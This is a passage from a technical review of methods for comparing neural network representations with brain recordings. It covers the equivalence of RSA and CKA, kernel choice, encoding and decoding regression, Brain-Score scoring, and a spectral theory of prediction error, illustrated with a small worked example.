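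RSA and CKA were developed in different research communities, but adding one step to RSA makes them equivalent. Williams published this result for the field in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (2024), and gave a short version in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025). He notes that mathematicians working on other problems had already proved essentially the same result.

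Let K = XXᵀ, and let D be the RDM of squared Euclidean distances, so that D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. If k is the column of K's diagonal entries and **1** is a column of n ones, the whole table is

D = k**1**ᵀ + **1**kᵀ − 2K.

Now take the centring matrix C = I − **11**ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a table by C on the left subtracts each column's mean, and multiplying by C on the right subtracts each row's mean. The first term of D has identical entries along each row, so subtracting row means turns it into zeros. The second has identical entries down each column, so subtracting column means does the same. K doesn't change, because the columns of X already have zero mean. Therefore

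CDC = −2K.

The same holds for the model's RDM and Gram matrix. In the cosine of the two centred RDMs, the factors of −2 multiply to 4 in the numerator, and the lengths contribute 2 · 2 = 4 in the denominator. These cancel, leaving the cosine of the two Gram matrices, which is linear CKA.

The first row of R's RDM is 0, 4, 16, 20. Every row and column has a mean of 10, so centring subtracts 10 from every entry. The first row becomes −10, −6, 6, 10, which is −2 times the first row of R's Gram matrix. Centring lowers the cosine between the RDMs of R and A from 0.79 to 0.47.

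The whitened cosine of R and A in the previous section was also 0.47. Diedrichsen and colleagues explain that the two scores match because of how errors in the distances arise. When the noise is equal and independent and the true responses are identical, errors in separate entries of the Gram matrix are uncorrelated. Errors in the distances are correlated only because several distances use the same entries. Going back to the Gram matrix or centring the RDM removes this correlation. The toolbox of van den Bosch and colleagues uses this shortcut. For 92 images, whitening directly would require inverting a 4,186 by 4,186 matrix, whereas CKA needs only 92 by 92 matrices.

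Williams points out that the equivalence lets researchers reuse results. Bounds on how many stimuli an accurate CKA estimate needs also apply to centred RSA, and statistical tests developed for RSA can be adapted to CKA. Problems with the Gram matrix also affect both scores. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four model neurons that each respond to half of the directions around a circle. If all four preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, a readout with adjusted weights recovers the direction just as well as before. But the Gram matrix for stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees changes, because each stimulus drives one neuron before the turn and two after it. The CKA between the two codes is 0.82, although they are equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike.

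### Why the two scores still differ in practice

The proof requires squared Euclidean distances, centring of both rows and columns, and a cosine over the whole table, including the diagonal. Most RSA studies do not meet all of these conditions. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), for example, reports RSA with Spearman correlation and CKA with a correction for the limited number of stimuli, and treats them as complementary. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) puts RSA and CKA in separate families of measures.

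Pearson correlation also subtracts a mean, but this differs from centring because it uses only the off-diagonal distances. After centring, the diagonal holds −2 times each stimulus's squared distance from the average response. In R and in A, all four pictures are equally far from the average, and this agreement supplies 100 of the 128 in the numerator of their CKA. Pearson correlation leaves out the diagonal and gives −0.04.

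Using plain rather than squared distances also changes the result. After centring, the cosine between matrices of plain Euclidean distances is the square of the distance correlation. This cosine is 0.68 for R and A.

The gap between CKA and RSA can be modest on real brain data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared CKA with Pearson RSA across patches of cortex, and their scores correlated at 0.91. CKA was relatively higher in a region of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which responds to objects, and lower in early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's greater weight on dominant dimensions.

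### Other kernels and topological RSA

The inner product is one example of a *kernel*, a function that takes two response patterns and returns a similarity. CKA works with other kernels as well, as long as they behave like inner products in some space, possibly one with many more dimensions. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

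which is 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli, so that uniform scaling still makes no difference.

The proof carries over to other kernels, because a kernel matrix always defines a table of squared distances, K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. For the RBF kernel, these are 2 − 2k(x, x′), which rises from 0 and levels off at 2 as x and x′ move apart. The kernel therefore keeps small differences between stimuli and flattens large ones.

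Topological RSA, proposed by Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, does something similar on purpose. It sets every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1, and rescales those in between linearly. They argue that noise makes very small distances unreliable, while very large ones may not matter, since moving two stimuli further apart doesn't help a readout that already tells them apart perfectly. Williams concludes that CKA with an RBF kernel is a form of topological RSA with centring. The match isn't exact for the thresholds themselves, because a lower threshold can put stimulus 1 at distance 0 from stimulus 2, and 2 at distance 0 from 3, while 1 and 3 remain apart. No arrangement of points has those distances, so no kernel produces them.

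The kernel width can determine which model scores higher. In the worked example, the median distance is 4 for R, A and B. The table lists the models' scores alongside each kernel's accuracy in the layer-matching test.

| Kernel | CKA of R and A | CKA of R and B | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.47 | 0.97 | 99.3% |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 0.49 | 0.96 | 99.3% |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 0.73 | 0.88 | 99.1% |
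| RBF, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 1.00 | 0.61 | 80.6% |

A wide kernel hardly flattens anything, so it behaves like the linear one and gives B the higher score. A narrow kernel assigns almost no similarity to any two distinguishable pictures. R and A both distinguish all four pictures, so they look nearly identical under this kernel, while B merges the pictures that differ only in size. Neither answer is wrong, but reporting RBF CKA at a single width decides in advance whether A or B looks more like R. The wider settings did equally well on the layer-matching test, so it offers little help in choosing between them.

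### Whether to centre

Williams's main argument for centring is that it makes a score of zero attainable. He gives a case with three stimuli in which CKA is 0 but uncentred cosine RSA is about 1/3, and notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower uncentred score. One unit per system is enough to produce such a case. If the responses to the three stimuli are 1, −1 and 0 in one system and 1, 1 and −2 in the other, they are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between stimuli are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and the cosine between these two sets is 18/54 = 1/3.

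Pearson RSA gives −1 for the same two systems, because the pair of stimuli furthest apart in one is the closest together in the other. Centring prevents CKA from distinguishing systems with opposite arrangements from systems that have nothing in common.

A CKA above zero is also weaker evidence of a match than it may seem. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that most models score close to 1. The equal-distances baseline from the previous section scores 0.70 with R.

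Noise complicates the choice further because centring doesn't remove it. Equal noise adds the same amount to every squared distance between different stimuli but leaves the diagonal at zero. With the noise from the previous section, which adds 4 to each of R's squared distances, A's CKA rises from 0.47 to 0.53 and B's falls from 0.97 to 0.94. As with distances, building the Gram matrix only from products of independent repeats corrects for this.

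Williams calls for more research on whether centring is desirable. Pearson correlation is better when opposite arrangements would themselves be a finding.

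## Encoding regression: predicting recordings from model activations

Encoding regression predicts brain recordings from model activations. It fits the regression on some of the stimuli and scores its predictions on the rest, as Yamins and colleagues did for IT cortex. RSA and CKA compare recordings and activations without this fitting step. Many model rankings still depend on encoding regression.

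In symbols, the prediction of the recording X is Yβ, where each column of β holds the weights for one recorded unit. *Ridge regression* picks the β that minimises

‖X − Yβ‖² + λ‖β‖².

The first term is the squared error on the training stimuli. The second is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The weights need a constraint like this because a network layer usually has far more units than an experiment has stimuli. Four centred pictures, for example, vary in only three independent directions, so any model with three independent units can fit any recording of them exactly, including the noise. For the same reason, the score has to come from stimuli that were not used in the fit.

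### The pipeline and its choices

The analyst first runs the stimuli through the network and stores the activations of one or more layers. A single layer can have about a million activations per image, so many analysts compress them before fitting. An early Brain-Score study, *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), kept 1,000 principal components. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* instead used a sparse random projection, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix of mostly zeros and roughly preserves the distances between stimuli. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, which covers more than 600 vision models, projects each layer to 30,000 dimensions when choosing between layers.

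Ridge regression can also do without compression, as Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*. Its predictions depend on the model only through inner products between stimuli, the same quantities that CKA compares. If K is the model's Gram matrix for the training stimuli, and the row k holds the inner products of a new stimulus with each of them, the predicted response to the new stimulus is

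k(K + λI)⁻¹X,

where X holds the recorded responses to the training stimuli. The computation never needs a separate weight for each of the million activations.

Compressing the features can change the findings as well as the amount of computation. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) predicted 66 people's fMRI responses to films from features of written descriptions. Using 128 feature dimensions instead of 64 substantially raised the average explained variance and made predictions significant across most of the cortex, including frontal regions. The paper warns that part of this change may come from the regression dividing variance differently between the description features and the visual features, which overlapped.

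Analysts then fit the weights by ridge regression or *partial least squares* (PLS). PLS finds the directions in the model's activations that covary most strongly with the recording, one after another, and predicts the recording from the first few. Using every direction is equivalent to ordinary least squares, and using fewer constrains the fit, much as increasing λ does in ridge regression.

Ridge regression also requires choosing λ, usually by testing several values on parts of the training data. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) picks a single λ for 1,000 patches of cortex from ten values between 10² and 10⁶. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) picks a separate λ for each target from 20 values between 10² and 10⁸, and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) picks one for each voxel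 or neuron from 21 values. With separate penalties, a noisy voxel's weights can be shrunk heavily without worsening the predictions for a reliable voxel.

With the weights fixed, the analyst predicts the held-out responses and computes the Pearson correlation between prediction and measurement for each recorded unit. Many then divide by a noise ceiling, which a later section explains. Finally, the analyst reduces these correlations to one number, and papers do this differently. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* averages the responses of four participants before fitting and reports the mean over all 1,000 patches. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) fits every voxel but usually keeps only the 25% whose responses agree best across people. That raises the score of any model and limits the conclusions to the parts of the brain where people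 respond alike.

Encoding regression also requires choosing a model layer. The left-right study lets each voxel have its own best layer and reports the highest correlation. The highest of many correlations is partly due to chance, so the best layer for one set of stimuli tends to do slightly worse on new ones. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* avoids this by choosing one layer per brain region using a fifth of the training images for validation, then refitting on all the training images before predicting the test images. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* also chooses one layer per region using only the training images, and uses the same layer for every subject in a data set.

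### How Brain-Score does it

Brain-Score's public benchmarks for monkey visual cortex still use PLS. They include 102 neurons from V1 and 103 from the next area, V2, recorded in response to synthetic textures. They also include 88 neurons from the intermediate area V4 and 168 from IT, recorded in response to grey objects on natural backgrounds. BERG's *brainscore_vision*, the manual of a package that uses these benchmarks to simulate neural responses, explains that the person who submits a model names the layer that stands for each area. Scoring therefore involves no search over layers, though submitters may have searched beforehand.

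Canatar and colleagues describe the rest of the default procedure, in which the software fits PLS with 25 components on 90% of the images and predicts responses to the other 10%. It takes the median correlation over neurons, divides it by the median noise ceiling, and averages the result over ten random splits. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports IT scores by the same 25-component method, so this was still the official method in 2026.

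The published score is also squared. In a sample run in Brain-Score's documentation, the raw correlation for IT is 0.225 and the ceiling is 0.816. Their ratio is 0.276, and the score is the square of that, 0.076. A reader who mistook the score for a correlation would greatly underestimate the model.

Newer benchmarks are moving to ridge regression. *LAION-fMRI benchmark* (KartikP, 2026) proposes adding fMRI recordings from five people to Brain-Score, with up to 5,833 images per person. The first version used ridge with λ fixed at 1. Within days, the main version switched to choosing λ by cross-validation from 21 values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰. This version divides the mean correlation over voxels by the ceiling and averages over the five people. The proposal was still open in early June 2026.

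Replacing PLS with ridge may matter less than it seems. Canatar and colleagues scored hundreds of network layers with both methods, and the scores correlated strongly in all four areas when the measure of success was the same. Penalty strength and feature scaling can matter more, as the worked example shows.

### Direction and penalty in the worked example

Four pictures are too few to hold any out, so the scores here use the same pictures as the fit. Each score is an R², pooled over both units, which is the share of the recording's total variance that the prediction accounts for.

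With λ = 0, model A predicts R perfectly, because an invertible linear map relates the two. Model B contains no information about size, which accounts for 20% of R's variance, so its R² is 0.80. R predicts both models perfectly, so regression from the recording to the models gives them equal scores.

B's 0.80 also depends on pooling the variance across units. If each unit is scored separately, B gets 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so its mean and median are both 0.50.

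A penalty λ changes the order. Ridge regression reproduces only the fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the recording's variation along each of the model's principal components, where s is the component's singular value. A's category component has s² = 4, so at λ = 4 ridge recovers half of R's category signal. A's size component has s² = 16, so ridge recovers 80% of R's size signal. B's category component also has s² = 16, so ridge recovers 80% of R's category signal from B. The table gives the resulting R² before and after *standardising* the models, which means rescaling each model unit to a variance of 1.

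| Penalty | A | B | A, standardised | B, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| λ = 4 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| λ = 16 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

B overtakes A once λ exceeds about 4.6, because B has R's strongest signal on a high-variance component, while A has it on a low-variance one that the penalty suppresses. Ridge regression therefore restores some of the preference for matching variances that RSA and CKA have and unpenalised regression lacks. Standardising the features undoes this here, because it gives A's two units equal variance, and A then leads at every penalty. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* and *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* both standardise, while many other analysts leave the features at their original scale.

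The amount of data matters in the same way. With four times as many pictures of the same four kinds, every s² would be four times as large. A penalty of 16 would then have the same effect as a penalty of 4 does now, and A would rank first again.

Scoring by correlation removes the effect in this example, because each of R's units follows a single feature and the penalty only shrinks its predictions, which leaves the correlation at 1. But real neurons often mix features, and then the effect can remain. If R is rotated by 45 degrees, so that both units respond to category and to size, the correlations favour A up to λ = 20 and B beyond that.

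### A theory of the prediction error

Canatar and colleagues explain which properties of a model determine its error on new stimuli. They apply a formula from earlier work on learning theory, which drew on statistical physics, to brain recordings.

For the worked example, the share of R's variance that ridge regression misses is

1 − R² = Σ Wᵢ (λ/(sᵢ² + λ))².

The sum runs over the directions in which responses can vary across stimuli. Wᵢ is the share of the recording's variance that lies along direction i. For A, W is 0.8 for category, its weak component, and 0.2 for size, its strong one. For new stimuli, the formula keeps this form, E(m) = Σ WᵢEᵢ(m), but now

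Eᵢ(m) = (κ/(mℓᵢ + κ))² / (1 − γ).

Here m is the number of training stimuli, and ℓᵢ is the model's variance along component i, or sᵢ²/n. Two further numbers, κ and γ, are the same for every component:

κ = λ + κ Σ ℓⱼ/(mℓⱼ + κ),  γ = Σ mℓⱼ²/(mℓⱼ + κ)².

The first equation has κ on both sides, so it has to be solved numerically. κ is the effective penalty, and it exceeds λ because a limited number of stimuli has to determine the weights for many components at once. When the model has more components than there are training stimuli, κ stays above zero even if λ is zero. A fit with a million activations and a few thousand images therefore still favors high-variance components without a ridge penalty. γ is roughly the number of components the fit has learned divided by the number of stimuli, and the error grows as γ approaches 1.

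Wᵢ, the *alignment*, is the amount of the brain's response variance that falls along the model's component i. Eᵢ is the share of that variance the regression still misses after m stimuli. It depends on the variances of the model's components, the number of stimuli and the penalty, but not on the brain. The regression learns high-variance components first, so it needs few stimuli if those components contain most of the brain's signal.

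Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 image networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and recurrent models. The V1 and V2 recordings were responses to 135 textures, and the V4 and IT recordings were responses to 3,200 object images. They fitted ridge regression with a negligible penalty, 10⁻¹⁴, on a random 60% of the stimuli and compared the measured error on all the stimuli with the formula's prediction. The R² between predicted and measured error was 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2. The agreement worsened when they trained on a larger share of the stimuli, mostly because a limited sample of stimuli gives poor estimates of a model's smallest variances. The formula also does not account for noise in the brain's responses.

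Rankings can change with the number of stimuli, m, because low-variance components contribute only when m is large. In ResNet18, the layer with the lowest IT error at small m had the highest at large m. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws*, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of stimulus–response pairs used to fit the mapping. Scores from data sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and brain area.

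#### The shape of the error

Two models with the same total error can distribute it differently across components. Canatar and colleagues describe the difference by summarising the products WᵢEᵢ with two numbers. The *error radius*, √Σ(WᵢEᵢ)², is the length of the vector of these products. The *error dimension*, (ΣWᵢEᵢ)²/Σ(WᵢEᵢ)², is 1 if all the error falls on one component and k if it spreads evenly over k. The total error is the radius times the square root of the dimension.

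The worked example has such a tie near λ = 4.6, where each model misses 24% of R's variance. About 96% of A's error is in category, and 83% of B's is in size. A has radius 0.23 and dimension 1.1, and B has radius 0.20 and dimension 1.4. We can tell from the radius and dimension that A's error is more concentrated, but we need the full list to see that the two models fail on opposite features.

In real networks, layers with similar errors differed in radius and dimension, though less than Canatar and colleagues had expected. Networks trained to resist *adversarial* images, which carry small changes designed to fool them, predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as ordinary networks, but their prediction error was concentrated on fewer components. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) finds that many distinct models are effectively equivalent in how well they match the brain. A later section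 discusses whether the top score identifies the right model.

#### What training changes

The same decomposition can show why one network predicts better than another. Training on images improved predictions in all four areas, though only slightly in V1. In V2, V4 and IT, the error radius fell and the error dimension rose, so the remaining error was smaller overall but spread over more components.

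Canatar and colleagues then combined the alignment values Wᵢ from a trained ResNet50, a common image network, with the variances ℓᵢ from an untrained one, and vice versa. They used the formula to calculate the IT error for each combination. The error was low when the alignment values came from the trained network. The untrained network's variances fell off much faster from one component to the next, but that made little difference to the total error. Training helped mainly by turning the network's components towards directions in which IT responses vary.

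Another test swapped the variances and alignments between the first and last layers of all 32 networks. In IT, the last layer's alignment gave the lower error, but in V1 the first layer's variances gave the lower error regardless of the alignment. A model can therefore predict a brain area well because its components point in the right directions or because its variance is spread across them in a useful way.

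### Do high-dimensional features raise scores by themselves?

A model with many strong components might predict the brain better simply because the regression has more components to use. The usual measure of how many strong components a model has is *effective dimensionality*, (Σℓᵢ)²/Σℓᵢ², which is 1 if all the variance lies along one component and grows as the variance spreads out. It is 1.47 for R and for A, and 1 for B. Effective dimensionality is different from the number of units. The 2019 Brain-Score study found only a modest relation between a layer's number of features and its V4 score (r = 0.46 for layers with more than 1,000 features), and none for IT.

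Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured effective dimensionality in 568 layers, mostly from networks of the ResNet family. Layers with higher dimensionality gave clearly better predictions of recordings from monkey IT. This relation held among copies of the same layer from differently trained networks, and separately within untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It also held in the human lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects. Overfitting can't explain the relation, since the scores came from held-out images and RSA without any fitting showed it too. Monkey V1 was an exception, perhaps because the stimuli there were simple textures.

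Their explanation starts from simulations that drew the brain's and the model's dimensions from one large set of possible image features. If models differ greatly in dimensionality and only moderately in alignment, the higher-dimensional ones are more likely to include the features the brain uses, so they score better. This would happen even if the brain used few dimensions. A high score would then partly reflect how wide a range of features the model has, from which regression picks out the useful ones.

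Canatar and colleagues found no strong relation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of their four areas. Much of the disagreement arises because Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature over all image positions before measuring dimensionality, to estimate how many kinds of feature a network has, whereas Canatar and colleagues used the full activations. When Canatar and colleagues also averaged over positions, the relation reappeared, most clearly in IT, but prediction errors were generally higher, so averaging had discarded useful information. Elmoznino and Bonner report a weaker relation without averaging.

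The result also depends on which networks are compared. Conwell and colleagues had found no relation between effective dimensionality and prediction accuracy across diverse trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that an architecture's normalisation layers can change effective dimensionality without making the features richer, so the measure is only comparable between similar architectures. This is reasonable, but it limits what dimensionality may explain to differences between similar networks, such as why one ResNet predicts IT better than another, and excludes why a transformer predicts it better than a ResNet.

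Newer evidence is mixed on whether a network needs training to predict visual cortex well. In 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested dozens of wide convolutional networks with random weights. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, certain changes in dimensionality brought these networks close to classic pretrained models at predicting monkey and human visual cortex. However, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that trained networks predicted monkey IT much better than untrained ones, with mean correlations of 0.355 and 0.162. Trained networks that had more dimensions in common with other models predicted IT better (r = 0.74), but among untrained networks, sharing dimensions with each other had almost no relationship to IT prediction (r = 0.06).

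These results can be reconciled if architecture and width supply a broad set of useful features, and training then strengthens the ones needed to represent natural images. Brain recordings also appear to be high-dimensional. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found response variance spread over a very large number of dimensions, many of which different people share. A model needs many feature dimensions to predict such a recording well, but in Canatar and colleagues' formula these dimensions help only if the recording also varies along them, so high-dimensional features alone don't guarantee a high score.

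### Maps taken from comparisons between animals

So far, the analyst has decided which maps from model to brain to allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing that decision on comparisons between animals. Two healthy mice have different neurons, so predicting one mouse's responses from another's already requires a map. A good model of a mouse should not need a more flexible map than the one needed between two mice. The paper defines the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible.

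There is a tradeoff between accuracy and strictness. Matching neurons one to one is very strict but predicts responses in other animals poorly, while a large neural network could map almost anything onto anything. The group therefore looked for maps that predict the same area in another subject well and different areas poorly. They measured this *specificity* with the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in other subjects, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. Scores near 1 mean that areas are easy to tell apart.

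They first tested the idea on artificial "subjects", copies of a network modelled on mouse visual cortex and trained from different random starting points. Ridge regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well. The cause was the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output. Across copies, the inputs to matching layers were almost linear functions of each other, but the outputs were not. At the next layer's inputs, the relation was close to linear again. They call this alternation *zippering*.

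The *zippering transform* undoes the activation function in the source network, applies a fitted linear map, and applies the activation function again to predict the target. It predicted matching layers more accurately than ridge regression and was better at telling layers apart. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns was not substantially more accurate, and it made layers harder to tell apart. *Soft matching*, which pairs individual units but allows populations of different sizes, did worse than ridge regression at both predicting matching layers and telling layers apart.

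The exact activation function in real animals is unknown, so the group used an approximation and tested it on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that saw 118 stimuli. The zippering transform again predicted other mice's responses best, followed by ridge regression and then soft matching. In human fMRI, with 1,000 images and seven visual areas, ridge regression predicted other people's responses best and zippering came close, perhaps because each voxel pools too many neurons for the activation function to have a visible effect. Sparser versions of linear regression also lost accuracy and specificity. These comparisons between people support the linear map that most analysts already use for fMRI.

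Thobani and colleagues map in both directions between model and brain, because any animal can serve as source or target when predicting another. Suppose model C consists of R's two units plus a third with responses 2, −2, −2 and 2 to the four pictures. C predicts R perfectly, but R can't predict the third unit at all and explains only 56% of C's variance. Predicting the model from the recording therefore reveals features that the model has and the recording lacks. It is also a check on models that score well only because they have a wide range of features.

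Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other, as in the cortex. The networks all predicted human visual cortex about equally well. When the cortex was used to predict the networks instead, scores were clearly higher for those trained with a moderate pressure to keep similar units together, which had also matched the layout of visual cortex best in earlier work.

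The reverse score can miss features that the model and the brain share, because a recording samples only some of a region's neurons. Noise in the recording also makes it a weaker predictor, and the group's ceiling corrects only for noise in the responses being predicted. On the mouse data, stricter maps separated candidate models more than flexible maps did when predicting the brain from the model, but less when predicting the model from the brain. With both directions averaged, the methods separated the models about equally.

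The inter-animal class is a provisional estimate. Thobani and colleagues compared only a handful of familiar methods, and they took the borders between brain areas as known when measuring specificity. They suspect that the true class is stricter than their linear maps, because some units seem to have similar tuning in different subjects, and an unconstrained linear map ignores this similarity.

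## Decoding regression: reading information out of recordings

Encoding regression predicts the recording from the model, whereas decoding regression uses the recording to predict something else, such as the category of the stimulus, a variable in the animal's task, or the activation of a model unit. The target is a column z with one value per stimulus, and the simplest decoder predicts it as Xw, a weighted sum of the recorded units. If the target is a label, a classifier picks the label from the weighted sum. As in encoding regression, the analyst often adds a ridge penalty and scores the predictions on held-out stimuli or trials. According to *Testing for interactions in multivariate data*, researchers using EEG or MEG usually decode each moment separately and plot the accuracy against the time since the stimulus appeared.

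In the worked example, suppose the target is size, coded +1 for the large objects (pictures 1 and 3) and −1 for the small ones (pictures 2 and 4). The weights (0, 1) recover it exactly from R, and the weights (0, ½) recover it exactly from A. Model B responds identically to pictures 1 and 2, and to pictures 3 and 4, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can read size from it. Its best linear prediction is 0 for every picture, and a classifier can do no better than chance. B nevertheless scored higher than A as a match for R under both RSA and linear CKA.

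Researchers use decoding to compare two systems in three ways. They compare how accurately they can decode the same target from each system, predict the model's unit activations from neural activity, or fit a readout to each system and measure how closely the two readouts agree.

### Comparing accuracy

A difference in decoding accuracy is more informative than equal accuracy, which is weak evidence of similarity because R, A and B all give perfect decoding of category. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) examined "digital twins" of mouse V1, which are networks built to predict the responses of V1 neurons. The researchers trained linear readouts of orientation, contrast and motion from the internal features of each frozen network. Every architecture supported useful readouts on two of the three tests, but accuracy differed substantially between architectures. Models of the same neurons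 can therefore differ in the information available to a linear readout.

These accuracies depend on the number of units, because more units usually carry more information. *Decoding dynamic visual scenes across the brain hierarchy* controlled for this by sampling 800 cells from each of nine brain areas, and found nearly the same results as with all the cells. Decoders trained on one area did about as badly as a shuffled baseline when tested on the others. This is not good evidence that the areas carry different information, because each decoder weight applies to a particular cell, and cells in different areas have no one-to-one correspondence.

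The other choice is how strong a decoder to use. *Data-driven ANN-based visual decoding enables unsupervised functional alignment* used a deep network to reconstruct videos from the spikes of single brain areas. The reconstructions from LIP, MT, IT and V4 had mean correlations with the original videos between 0.9977 and 0.9986, so the score barely separated these four areas, although they sit at different stages of visual processing. Two frontal areas scored clearly lower.

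Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the dependence on the decoder explicit. For a family of decoders V, the *usable information* about a target is

I(X → z) = H(z) − H(z | X),

where H(z) is the lowest average prediction loss that a member of V can reach without seeing the responses, and H(z | X) is the lowest it can reach with them. Take the target that groups pictures 1 and 4 against 2 and 3. A linear classifier gets no usable information about it from R, because each of R's units is uncorrelated with the target. A decoder that can multiply the two units together recovers it perfectly, which is one bit. Two systems that look different to a weak decoder may therefore look the same to a stronger one.

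### Predicting model units from neurons

A decoder can also predict a network's internal features. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) recounts that Horikawa and Kamitani did this with human fMRI in 2017. Activity in early visual areas corresponded to a network's lower layers, and activity in higher areas to its higher layers. Later work produced a picture of what the person saw by adjusting an image until its network features matched the decoded ones.

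Used as a test of similarity, decoding regression is encoding regression with the two systems swapped, so it predicts model units from neurons. The two directions can give very different results. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) compared networks with recordings from macaque IT. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction from one monkey to another was about equally good in both directions. The final study, published in March 2026, used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

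In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) used ridge regression to predict each unit in one late layer of an image network from 168 IT sites, over 3,200 images. After correction for noise, the sites explained on average 12% of the variance in the model's units.

They then retrained the network with an added term in its training objective that controlled how steeply variance falls from one principal component to the next. With the steepest fall, the neurons explained 29% of the model's variance, and 45% for the best-predicted fifth of its units. The harmonic mean of the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the drop in how well the model predicts the neurons as modest, but these averages imply that the variance it explained in them fell from more than 40% to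 only about 33%. The retrained networks also had lower effective dimensionality, so part of the gain may come from the neurons having fewer dimensions to predict.

Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, takes the asymmetry to mean that networks represent more dimensions than brains do, perhaps including many fragile features that do not generalise. He notes that Muzellec and Kar found higher scores for networks trained to resist adversarial images. Other studies have found that brains and networks share a small set of dimensions, but they used methods that mostly detect high-variance directions. Mineault therefore suggests that this small shared set can coexist with many low-variance dimensions specific to each network.

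The small number of recorded neurons is a competing explanation, as it was for the reverse scores of Thobani and colleagues. Linear predictions from 168 sites can vary in at most 168 independent directions across the 3,200 images. The monkey-to-monkey result only partly rules this out, because the limit applies equally in both directions when the two recordings have similar numbers of sites, but a whole network layer has far more units than the recording it is compared with. A model reduced to the same number of units as recorded sites would be a closer control.

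*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) provides separate evidence that the predictable units matter. The model units that could be predicted best from IT were also better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how accurately humans and macaques tell objects apart. A limited sample of neurons could make many units look unpredictable, but it would not obviously explain why the predictable ones match behaviour better.

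### How closely two readouts agree

Harvey and colleagues showed that several geometric scores already measure the agreement between decoders, averaged over many targets. For a target z, they choose the weights w on the recording that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards a readout that rises and falls with the target, and the second penalises the weights. The matrix G = aC + bI sets the kind of penalty, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the units. The aC part penalises strong activity in the neuron that receives the readout, and the bI part penalises large weights, which in a brain would mean strong synapses.

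Setting the derivative to zero gives w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n. The readout is therefore

Xw = K_X z, with K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

The same steps, with the model's own G, give K_Y z as the model's best readout. The agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, zᵀK_X K_Y z. Suppose z is random, and its values for different stimuli are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. The average agreement is then the trace of K_X K_Y, and dividing it by the Frobenius norms of K_X and K_Y gives a cosine, as in CKA.

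The penalty determines which score comes out:

- With G = bI, K_X is a multiple of the Gram matrix XXᵀ, so the cosine is linear CKA.
- With G = C, the size of each principal component cancels. If the two systems have equally many units, the cosine is the average squared correlation that CCA finds.
- With G = C + λI, the weights are those of ridge regression, and the average squared difference between the readouts is the square of a distance called GULP, proposed in 2022.

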